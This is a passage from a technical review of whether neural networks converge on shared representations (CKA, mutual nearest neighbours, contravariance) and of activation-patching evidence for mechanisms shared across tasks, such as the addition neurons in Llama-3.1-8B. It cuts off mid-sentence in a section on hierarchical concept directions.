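$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

For a tiny example, suppose two networks represent each of six words by a single number.

| | robin | sparrow | trout | salmon | oak | birch |
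|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

With $k = 1$, each of the six words has the same nearest neighbour in both networks (for example, "sparrow" for "robin" and "salmon" for "trout"), so mKNN is 1. But fish are closer than trees to birds in only one of the networks, and CKA, which equals the squared correlation when each representation is a single number, is only 0.25. If "birch" were at 2.5 in network B, its nearest neighbour would be "sparrow", but the nearest neighbour of "oak" would still be "birch", so mKNN would fall only to 5/6.

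A few very large activations can also distort CKA. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of two language models, Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base, before and after training. CKA fell from above 0.8 to below 0.02, which would mean that training had destroyed nearly all their similarity. But neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30.

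### The dispute over global convergence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that width and depth can each make larger models look more alike by chance. For two unrelated representations with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, CKA is roughly proportional to $d/n$, a ratio that ranged from 0.19 to 8 in their comparisons. The chance level of mKNN is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

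To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that images were paired with the wrong text, and then recomputed the best match over all layers. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise without any real correspondence. They took the 95th percentile of these scores (with the observed score included among them) as a threshold $\tau$ and rescaled the observed score $s$:

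$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with one vision model and one language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

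Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration can remove a real trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for the best match over layers, even if another pair has the best real match. For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 would get a calibrated score of 0.22. A large model with a raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.20 would get 0.19, so calibration would reverse their order.

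Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between CKA and model size, which is 1 if every larger model scores higher. Calibrating the best match changed the correlation from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family and from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ. In Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families they tested.

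That reopens the question of global convergence but does not answer it. The LLaMA-1 family had only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers *before* taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed, to −0.88. Even the neighbourhood trend, which both sides accept, depends on how researchers prepare the activations. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, leaving extreme values unclipped changed the trend in mKNN from 0.84 to −0.92.

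Vision and language models have something in common, but most of their fine-grained neighbourhoods differ. On photographs with captions, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.091 for 10 neighbours among 256 images, so a typical vision model and language model shared fewer than one neighbour in ten. Among 16,384 images, the overlap was 0.0085. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) had taken a similar drop as evidence that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to scale, because the 10 images nearest to a given image are much closer to it in a large collection than in a small one. The overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

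### Structure and distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between mKNN and CKA mixes up two differences. CKA is more global than mKNN, but it also depends on numerical similarities, while mKNN depends only on which inputs are neighbours. To separate the two differences, the paper uses a global measure that does not compare numerical similarities. It builds a minimum spanning tree for each network, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees share.

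In the same kind of comparison, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and tended to grow with model size. You and colleagues then gave less credit to shared links and neighbours whose lengths differed between the networks. When they set the penalty so that a 10% difference in length removed about 60% of the credit, the scores fell to 39% of their original level for neighbours and 35% for trees. Such a penalty necessarily lowers the scores, but the growth with model size also weakened for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. So whether a measure compares relations or distances seems to matter more than whether it is local or global.

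However, much of the spanning tree reflects local structure. In the six-word example, each tree has five links. Both networks share the three that join nearest neighbours (robin–sparrow, trout–salmon, oak–birch), but neither of the two that join the groups. Shi and colleagues proved that every such tree contains each input's link to its nearest neighbour, and found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by real vision and language models. The remaining overlap usually exceeded chance, but they could not establish that it grew with model size.

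Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why two networks might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Suppose each network represents an object as a sum of vectors for its attributes, so that "robin" is roughly bird plus small plus wild. If two networks assign the same attributes but weight them differently, objects that share many attributes will be neighbours in both, but the distances will vary. In their experiments, sparse features extracted from different models often agreed better across text and images than the full activations did. Agreement was also higher for common words than for rare ones. Stronger models may therefore converge partly because they have more training data, which makes their estimates of each word's attributes less noisy.

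None of this requires that the models approach reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations agree across kinds of data but rejects the Platonic explanation. It argues that representations could not converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model is not a representation. It also notes that the formal version of the Platonic argument assumes that every sensor captures events without losing information. That is a strong assumption for captions, which leave out most of what an image shows. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that touch can convey shape but not colour.

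### Why hard tasks might force similar solutions

Cao and Yamins (2024) described a more general reason for convergence, which they named the contravariance principle. It holds that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can solve it, and the more alike any two solutions should be. The principle began as an informal idea, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned a version of it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

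They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map (plus a constant shift) turns one network's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual neurons match up to rescaling. Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. A neuron that outputs $\max(t, 0)$, for example, has a kink in its response at $t = 0$, and a linear map that loses no information cannot remove it. If the networks still match after the nonlinearity, their kinks must lie in the same places, which forces individual neurons to correspond.

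The argument covers only neurons that the task uses, meaning that the inputs fall on both sides of the kink and the next layer responds to the difference. Let $m_\ell$ be the smallest number of used neurons in layer $\ell$ with which a network of this design can solve the task, and let $d_\ell$ be the number of neurons in that layer of the first network. The share of neurons that match is then at least

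$$\frac{m_\ell}{d_\ell}$$

If the task needs at least 80 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 80% of them match. $m_\ell$ also defines the task's difficulty. A second set of theorems shows that when the task is hard enough and the solution is close enough to minimal, weak alignment at the last layer extends back to all earlier layers.

This strengthens Nayebi's earlier result, which allowed any invertible relabelling between the two networks' memories. But the guarantee is weak for networks with spare capacity. If the layer had 1,000 neurons and the task still needed only 80, the theorem would guarantee a match for 8% of the neurons. Large language models probably have plenty of spare capacity, and nobody knows $m_\ell$ for predicting text.

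An experiment on small recurrent networks, which read their input step by step and carry a state forward, partly supports the principle. In the Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, researchers trained 50 networks on each of several tasks involving memory, integration, pattern generation and decisions. Harder tasks produced more similar activity over time and more similar behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but less similar weights.

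### Moving activations from one network to another

Similarity scores do not show whether a network uses what it shares with another network. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that these scores also do not determine what an activation represents. If a horse in poor light triggers the same activity as a dog, we cannot tell from correlation alone whether that activity represents dogs or anything that looks like a dog. They recommend studying what the activity does in a particular task, which requires interventions.

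Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extended activation patching to pairs of networks. The main task was counting. A network read between 1 and 20 symbols, followed by a signal, and then had to produce the same number of responses. After training networks to more than 99.99% accuracy, Grant froze their weights and learned a rotation (with a scaling factor) for each, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, intended to collect the information that matters for behaviour in the first few coordinates. The intervention replaces those coordinates in network B with the ones from network A and then rotates back:

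$$h_B^{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big((I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big)$$

Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activation vectors, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and $D$ keeps only the chosen coordinates. If A has counted seven symbols and B has counted three, a successful transplant makes B produce seven responses. Grant tested transplants in both directions and reported the lower accuracy.

Transplants worked well between recurrent networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and as few as 4 of 128 dimensions were enough to transfer the behaviour. Transplants between a recurrent network and a transformer mostly failed, although the two networks' internal states were fairly similar by CKA. They failed because, as earlier work found, the recurrent network keeps a running count, whereas the transformer recomputes the count from the symbols at each step, so changing its current state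 does not change the count. Two networks can therefore behave identically and score well on similarity while computing the answer differently.

The method is also stricter than model stitching, an older technique that replaces one network's whole activation vector with a vector translated from another network by a learned map. Stitching worked almost perfectly in Grant's networks even when the map passed only two dimensions. The map only has to produce one vector that gives each correct output, and doesn't have to account for the rest of the receiving network's state.

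*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* describes an experiment on Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on a single language. Inserting activations from one model into another, without any learned mapping between their activations, shifted the second model's predictions towards the corresponding meaning. The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers. The transfer is surprising because nothing in ordinary training obviously leads separately trained networks to use the same coordinates for the same concept.

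Researchers usually do learn a translation between models. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, used a linear map to carry steering vectors from one language model to another. A steering vector is a direction that pushes a model's output towards some concept when added to its activations. They found that the map also worked for other concepts, and that vectors from small models could control larger ones. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, did the same within one model family. For example, they transferred a direction for dogs from Gemma-2B to the larger Gemma-9B, which then continued an unrelated sentence with a dog-catcher and fleas. Their hypothesis covers only models that share training data and split text into tokens the same way,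 so it is much narrower than the Platonic one.

Transfer between less closely related models is patchier. In August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit reported a two-stage test of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base, which come from four different developers. In the first stage, a small network learned to translate one model's activations into another's. It was then tested on 20 new questions to see whether each translated activation was closest to the receiving model's own activation for the same question. For three pairs of models that read text from left to right, this was true 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, the result was 5%, the same as chance.

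In the second stage, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the translated activation at a middle layer while the receiving model answered a blank prompt, then checked whether the model's text was closest to the original question. The control used the activation for a wrong question instead. From Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, the text matched in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none for the control. From Qwen2 or Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B, it never matched, although the translations into Mistral had been just as good in the first stage.

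Cárdenas Piepereit concluded that transfer depends on architecture. The evidence is weak, because the single success only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.047$) and its 30 trials reused ten questions. Both failures involved Mistral-7B, which is the same broad type of transformer as Phi-3-mini, so the cause could be something peculiar to Mistral-7B or to where the activation was inserted. The experiment does show that an activation can be recognisable after translation and still have no detectable effect on the receiving model's output.

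### Agreement between networks and reuse within one

All these comparisons match inputs that mean the same thing: an image and its caption, a sentence and its translation, or two counts of seven. They don't show whether either network uses one mechanism in two domains. Even if transplanting the representation of "six months after August" between two networks worked every time, both networks might handle months and sums with separate neurons.

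Training a network on many tasks does not guarantee that it will use a shared mechanism for them. A network that must do both sums and calendar questions has fewer possible solutions than one that does only sums, but those solutions still include ones with a separate mechanism for each task. Something else, such as a shortage of neurons, would have to make a shared mechanism more likely.

In Grant's experiments, related tasks did not lead to a common code. Some recurrent networks had to reproduce the number of symbols, others had to give the remainder after dividing it by 4, and others had to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Each network's behaviour fitted a single internal variable for number, but transplanting that variable worked less well between networks trained on different tasks. Each network learned only one task, so the experiments do not show what a network would do if it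 learned all three. Testing that requires moving activations between domains inside one network.

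## Interventions inside a model: one mechanism used in several domains

Activation patching can test whether two domains share a mechanism by copying activations from a prompt in one domain into a prompt in the other. The hard part is choosing what to overwrite. Copying an entire activation vector from "6+8=" into a question about months also copies the information that the source prompt was a sum, so the model may just answer 14.

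### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Early studies patched whole components, such as the attention heads that work in parallel within each attention layer. A circuit is the set of components through which a network produces a particular behaviour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model. In one task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must continue with "Matthew". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of the pencil.

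Replacing the output of one head changes the input of every later component, so ordinary activation patching mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with its effects through other heads. Merullo and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which holds the later heads at their original activations, except for those whose response they wanted to measure. They started with the heads that had the largest direct effect on the output, then looked for the heads that influenced those, and so on back through the network.

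Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word ("Robert" or "pencil") and end with mover heads, which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. In between, the circuit for names uses inhibition heads to direct the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the circuit for colours uses a different set of heads to direct them towards the right colour. When each circuit was defined as the most important 2% of heads at each stage, the two contained 32 distinct heads, of which 25 (78%) belonged to both.

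Merullo and colleagues also used the names circuit to work out how to repair the colours circuit. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The researchers forced four heads to attend to the two wrong colours. Three were inhibition heads, and the fourth lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit, so the connection between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours too, even though the model normally uses it poorly there. This is more informative than the gain in accuracy, which is not evidence of a hidden ability because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend.

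The 78% figure depends on the 2% threshold, and a head that matters for both tasks could carry different information in each. Patching only the part of an activation that represents one quantity, such as a sum, would give stronger evidence of a shared computation.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds that part by training. The researcher first writes down a causal model of the computation. For the calendar questions, it might be that the number of the starting month and the offset determine a sum, and the sum determines the answer. To look for the starting month at a particular layer, the researcher takes pairs of prompts, an original $o$ and a counterfactual $c$, and patches as follows:

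$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

Here $h_o$ and $h_c$ are the activation vectors for the two prompts, and the $k$ columns of $R$ are orthogonal unit vectors. $R^\top h$ gives the coordinates of $h$ along those directions. The patch replaces these coordinates with those from the counterfactual prompt and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons, with $h_o = (3, 1)$, $h_c = (5, 5)$ and $R$ the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The coordinate along $R$ is 2.6 for the original and 7 for the counterfactual, so the patch adds 4.4 times $(0.6, 0.8)$ and gives $(5.64, 4.52)$. Neither neuron's new value matches its value in either prompt, but the coordinate along $R$ is 7, as in the counterfactual, and the coordinate at right angles to $R$ is still −1.8, as in the original. DAS can thus move a quantity that the network spreads over many neurons.

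An optimiser adjusts $R$, with the network's weights fixed, until the patched network gives the answers that the causal model predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs measures how well the subspace works. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and tested on 512, using only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. Their subspaces had at most 16 of the 4,096 available dimensions.

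Because DAS optimises for the predicted answers, high accuracy on the task it was run on is partly a product of the search. As a harder test, Feucht and colleagues ran DAS separately for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, then used the resulting subspaces to patch from one task to another, which DAS had not optimised for.

### How Llama adds six months to August

When Llama-3.1-8B is asked which month comes six months after August, it first copies the offset (six) to the last token, at about layer 15, and then the starting month (August), by layer 18. Just before the MLP of layer 18, Feucht and colleagues could swap the starting point or the offset separately, with an interchange intervention accuracy between 93% and 99% for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, the accuracy for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could swap the answer, with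 an accuracy of 85% for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks. So the MLP seems to combine the two inputs.

The cross-task patches show that the model combines its inputs into a sum. If the later layers use this sum, patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February. At layer 18, these patches produced the predicted month about as often as the unmodified model answers such questions correctly. Across months, weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%.

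In the other direction, patching activity from "six months after August" into a sum such as "3+5=" should change the answer to 14. The patched model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Activity from questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced 3 and 15 respectively, although the answer to both questions is March. A model that had moved round a circle of twelve months could not have distinguished these sums. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the circle of months for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

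#### When the sum is right and the month is wrong

The model answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a larger sum (the offsets went up to 24). It got twenty months after October wrong, for example. The sum is 20 + 10 = 30, and subtracting 24 for two full years leaves 6, or June. When Feucht and colleagues patched activity from such failed questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. In those cases, the model had completed the step that months questions share with ordinary addition but had failed to convert the sum into a month.

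The patch also succeeded on only a little over 60% of all months questions, so the other 37% may reflect failures of the patch rather than of addition. The sum seems to be about as available after a wrong answer as after a right one, which suggests that most of the errors arise in the conversion. How the model performs the conversion is unknown, but it probably does not rely on a general skill with remainders, since Llama-3.1-8B does worse when asked for the same remainders in plain arithmetic.

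If transfer were measured only by test scores, a wrong month would count as a failure even when the model had done the addition correctly. Further training on sums might do little for these questions, because the model already performs the shared step but can't reliably use its result.

#### Clocks for numbers

Feucht and colleagues also examined how the model encodes the sum $n$ by training linear probes on addition prompts to recover $\sin(2\pi n/T)$ and $\cos(2\pi n/T)$, where $T$ is a period. These two values give the position of a hand on a clock with $T$ hours. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The numbers 4 and 14 have the same position on the clock with period 10 but opposite positions on the clock with period 20, so several clocks together can identify a number, at least up to 100. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every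 clock, which is consistent with the model sometimes giving answers that are 100 too high.

The probes had never seen a question about months, but the researchers could use them to change the answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Setting the clocks to 6 should change the answer to June. To set them to a target $n'$, they changed the activation at layer 18 to

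$$\tilde h = h + \sum_T \Big[(\alpha r_T \sin\theta_T - \hat s_T)\,\hat w^{\sin}_T + (\alpha r_T \cos\theta_T - \hat c_T)\,\hat w^{\cos}_T\Big]$$

where $\theta_T = 2\pi n'/T$ is the target position, $\hat s_T$ and $\hat c_T$ are the current probe readings, $r_T = \sqrt{\hat s_T^2 + \hat c_T^2}$ is the length of the hand, and the $\hat w$ are the probe directions. On average, this moved the predictions towards the intended answer in all four tasks.

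However, the intervention needed a scaling factor of $\alpha = 10$, which makes each hand ten times its normal length. Even then, it worked for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January". So these directions influence the answer in every domain, but other information at that layer can still override the intervention. An intervention this strong also puts the network in a state it would not normally reach. The cross-task patches are better evidence because they insert activity that the network itself produced for another prompt.

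#### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues searched the MLP of layer 18 for the neurons that compute the sum, selecting those whose output lies largely within the DAS subspace for the answer. With a threshold chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons for sums, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons found for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28, except for one hours neuron. The 28 make up 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. The table gives the model's accuracy with those neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in that MLP switched off instead. The calendar and clock questions here have offsets of up to one full cycle.

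| Task | Unmodified | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The neurons fall into groups by period. The two neurons with period 2 track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours. If the correct answer were August, for example, August would become less likely and July and September more likely. Performance on every task stayed well above chance when all 28 neurons were removed, so other parts of the network can partly perform these tasks.

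Weekdays fit the account less well. The patches worked best with Monday numbered 5, while the steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing results, and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The loss of accuracy without the 28 neurons does not depend on the numbering, so it is still good evidence that the model uses them for weekdays too. The study covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

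### Moving an interval from hours to months

In those questions, the prompt states the offset. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, studied prompts in which the model has to infer it. In these prompts, a conference from month $A$ to month $B$ lasts as long as the period from month $C$ to a month that the model must supply. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are January, March and May, the offset is $\gamma = B - A = 2$ and the answer is $C + \gamma$, or July.

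They isolated the interval by averaging. They ran the model on all 1,728 combinations of three months and recorded the activation at the last token, $\phi(A, B, C)$. Let $\mu$ be the average over all the combinations, and let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the parts that depend on $A$ alone and on $B$ alone. The part that depends on the combination of $A$ and $B$ is then

$$h_{AB} = \mathbb{E}_C[\phi(A,B,C)] - \mu - h_A - h_B$$

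A calendar with two months shows why this picks out the interval. Suppose one neuron has activation 1 if $A$ and $B$ are the same month and 0 if they differ. Its average is 0.5 whichever month $A$ is, and likewise for $B$, so $h_A$ and $h_B$ are both zero. All the variation, plus or minus 0.5, is in $h_{AB}$. In general, the starting month alone carries no information about the interval's length, so any information about it must be in the part that depends on both months.

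In the middle layers, the vectors $h_{AB}$ were similar for pairs of months with the same interval. Arora and colleagues then tested whether the model used them. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting $h_{AB}$ from the activation did the most damage at layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 onwards, the damage came from subtracting $h_{ABC}$, the part that depends on all three months, which by then tracks the answer. Removing $h_{AB}$ at layer 15 also stopped the answer part from appearing at layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition neurons.

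The model encodes the other two differences, between $B$ and $C$ and between $C$ and $A$, in an equally orderly way, but removing them had little effect on its answers. A regular geometric pattern is therefore no better evidence than a successful probe that the model uses the information. The same order of events occurred in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, though the change was more gradual in the Gemma models.

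To test for sharing between domains, they wrote matching prompts with times from 1 to 12 o'clock. They removed $h_{AB}$ from a months prompt and inserted the vector for the corresponding hours, with 1 o'clock standing for January, 2 o'clock for February, and so on. This recovered much of the accuracy lost by removing the original vector. They also averaged the vectors for each interval and used the averages for steering. For example, replacing a two-month interval with a six-hour one should move the answer from July to November. Such replacements pushed the model towards the shifted answers, much as vectors from the months prompts did. The researchers had not trained a map between the domains, so the vectors for months and hours must already lie along compatible directions.

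In the two Llama models, the only ones that could take the hours prompts, moving the interval from hours to months improved performance, but moving it from months to hours lowered accuracy below that of the unmodified model. Success in one direction is therefore not enough to conclude that two representations are interchangeable. One possible reason for the difference is that Llama-3.1-8B is better at the hours version of the task, so its hours vectors may encode the interval more cleanly, but the experiments do not test this.

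The later representation of the answer, $h_{ABC}$, transferred less reliably. Moving it between months and hours helped in the Llama models, but for most other combinations of model and domain it recovered little of the accuracy lost by removing the original. Arora and colleagues then learned a rotation between the main directions of the two domains, using 70% of the variations in wording. The rotation greatly improved transfer on the other 30%.

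The answers in the two domains therefore form a similar pattern, but the pattern is often in different parts of the activation space. The researchers supplied the rotation, and the experiment does not show that the network has one of its own. I therefore consider the interval, which moved without a rotation, much better evidence of a shared mechanism. The contrast also fits the failed calendar questions, where the shared step worked but the month-specific step did not.

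### Linking operations from separate tasks

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) aimed to take operations that a model performs in separate tasks and combine them in a new task. They studied operations such as LOAD, which retrieves a value from a table of records, ADD, and COMPARE, which determines whether one number is greater than, less than or equal to another.

They first checked what the model passes on after it selects a record but before LOAD. They copied part of the model's activity from a prompt that asked for Alice's job into a run with a different table and a prompt that asked for Bob's city. The patched model answered "Lima", which was Alice's city in the second table. If the copied activity had contained Alice's job, the model should have answered "doctor". The activity had changed which record the model looked up, while the field and the value came from the new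 prompt. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

To link two operations, Chen and colleagues trained two further maps. A return map converts the first operation's result from the activations into a common format, and a cast converts that format into an input for the second operation. They fitted each map on its own source task and then froze it, using no examples that combined the two operations. Across the three links they tested (LOAD to ADD, LOAD to COMPARE, and ADD to COMPARE), the second operation gave the right result 84% to 95% of the time with the maps, and never when they copied the activations across without them.

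Feucht and colleagues could patch a sum from one task to another because the network already used the same directions for both. Here, each operation could use the previous one's output only after the researchers converted it with the maps. The links therefore show that separately identified operations can be made to work together, but not that the model itself connects them this way.

The researchers then ran whole tasks with no further fitting. In the longest of the main tasks, the program had to look up a sensor reading, add a correction and compare the result with an alert threshold. The next table gives the accuracy of the linked operations, the model answering in one pass, and a version that wrote each intermediate result into the next prompt as text.

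| Task | Linked operations | One-pass answer | Intermediate results as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a two-part route (LOAD twice, ADD) | 71% | 93% | 95% |
| Production quota (ADD, COMPARE) | 83% | 58% | 97% |
| Catalogue prices (LOAD twice, COMPARE) | 80% | 96% | 100% |
| Sensor reading in Qwen2.5-14B (LOAD, ADD, COMPARE) | 81% | 33% | 100% |

Linking beat one-pass answers on the production quota and the sensor task, but did worse on the other two. Passing the results as text worked better than linking on all four, except that Gemma-4-12B scored 81% either way on the sensor task. On that task, Qwen was right in 42% of cases where the reading exactly equalled the threshold and 100% of the others, so the maps probably carry numbers slightly inaccurately.

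The chain uses the values that pass through it. When the researchers redirected LOAD to another sensor, the final comparison matched the new sensor's reading in 99% of cases for Qwen and 92% for Gemma. Accuracy declined gradually as chains got longer, to 85% with ten operations when no reading equalled the threshold.

An external program places the inputs and triggers each operation. In a further experiment, Qwen worked out the right sequence of operations for all 400 questions, but the external program still carried it out. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the model runs the whole sequence internally. This limits what the result shows about transfer, because a model has no such program when it faces a new task.

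### Can the method fit any explanation?

DAS and similar methods look for a map between a network's activations and the variables of a causal model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be flexible enough, such a search will always succeed. Instead of choosing directions with $R$, suppose that the researcher applies any invertible function to the activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and then applies the inverse. Under five assumptions, some function of this kind gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy for any network and any causal model:

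- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the causal model can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies, roughly, on each activation identifying its input. The function can therefore determine what was swapped, compute what the causal model would answer, and supply an activation that produces that answer. For example, on the months questions that Llama answers correctly, adding and then converting gives the same answers as moving round a circle of months, so a sufficiently flexible map could "confirm" both explanations.

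Sutter and colleagues also showed this in experiments. They used language models from the Pythia family and the task from the GPT-2 study, continuing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible map, they could align the causal model with perfect accuracy even to untrained models with random weights. They also aligned it to small trained models that could not do the task. In a simpler network, linear maps worked well in the early layers and poorly in the third, which would normally be taken as evidence of where the network stores its variables. Flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer, so they did not show this difference between layers.

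One reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and in the largest Pythia model they examined in detail, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. But the restriction is hard to justify, because nothing guarantees that a network stores its variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pre-trained large language model, though they mention one in small recurrent networks. This gives the restriction some support, but it would give more if researchers had searched as hard for non-linear representations as for linear ones.

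Another reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and such a map may overfit so severely that it fails on new inputs. This objection holds for the theorem but not for the experiments, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples. New examples of the same kind are therefore too weak a test, and a map should also have to predict the results of interventions unlike those used to fit it.

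By that standard, the evidence for shared addition in Llama-3.1-8B holds up well. Feucht and colleagues fitted low-dimensional linear subspaces to each task separately, then predicted the effect of patching between tasks. They needed DAS to select the 28 neurons they switched off, but no map to interpret the result. Arora and colleagues computed their interval vectors by averaging, without searching for a map that gives the right answer. *Latent Assembly* depends more on learned maps, and the best evidence for those maps is that they worked on combinations of operations not used to fit them.

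Even a linear patch can also mislead by changing the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. To test for this, Chen and colleagues built pairs of small transformers that behaved identically. In each pair, the later layers of the first transformer used a particular internal value, while those of the second used a duplicate of it. Patching the original value changed the output as predicted in all 64 tests of the first transformer and in none of the tests of the second.

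The researchers applied similar logic to Qwen and Gemma, using pairs of prompts that differed in one place and had different answers. Swapping only the small subspace they had identified changed the answer to that of the other prompt 89% to 99% of the time. Swapping everything except that subspace did so at most 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the models normally use those subspaces for LOAD, ADD and COMPARE within each task, although the researchers still supplied the links between the tasks.

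## Interventions inside a model: features that work in only one domain

Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Other experiments, some on the same model, have found features that change the output in one domain but have little effect on it in another.

### Concept hierarchies in five domains

A network might use one general mechanism to get from a thing to the category above it, or a separate one for each subject. Examples of such steps are going from Tokyo to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia, or from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied these steps in five domains: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used two Llama and two Qwen models, and kept only items whose parent category the model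 could pick correctly from a list.

Let $s$ be the activation vector for "Tokyo" at an earlier layer, and $o$ the vector for "Japan" at a later one. The researchers approximated the network's own computation by a linear map:

$$o \approx Ws + b$$

$W$ is the average, over a few examples (normally eight), of how small changes in $s$ would change $o$. Running the map backwards turns the vector for a parent category, such as "Japan", into a direction in the space where the network encodes "Tokyo". Averaging this direction over examples with that parent and scaling the result to length 1 gives $v$, the direction for "part of Japan".

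Each direction gets two scores. Decoding accuracy is the share of items whose activation has its largest inner product with the direction for the right parent. Causal success measures steering. To move Paris from France to Germany, the researchers changed its activation at every layer:

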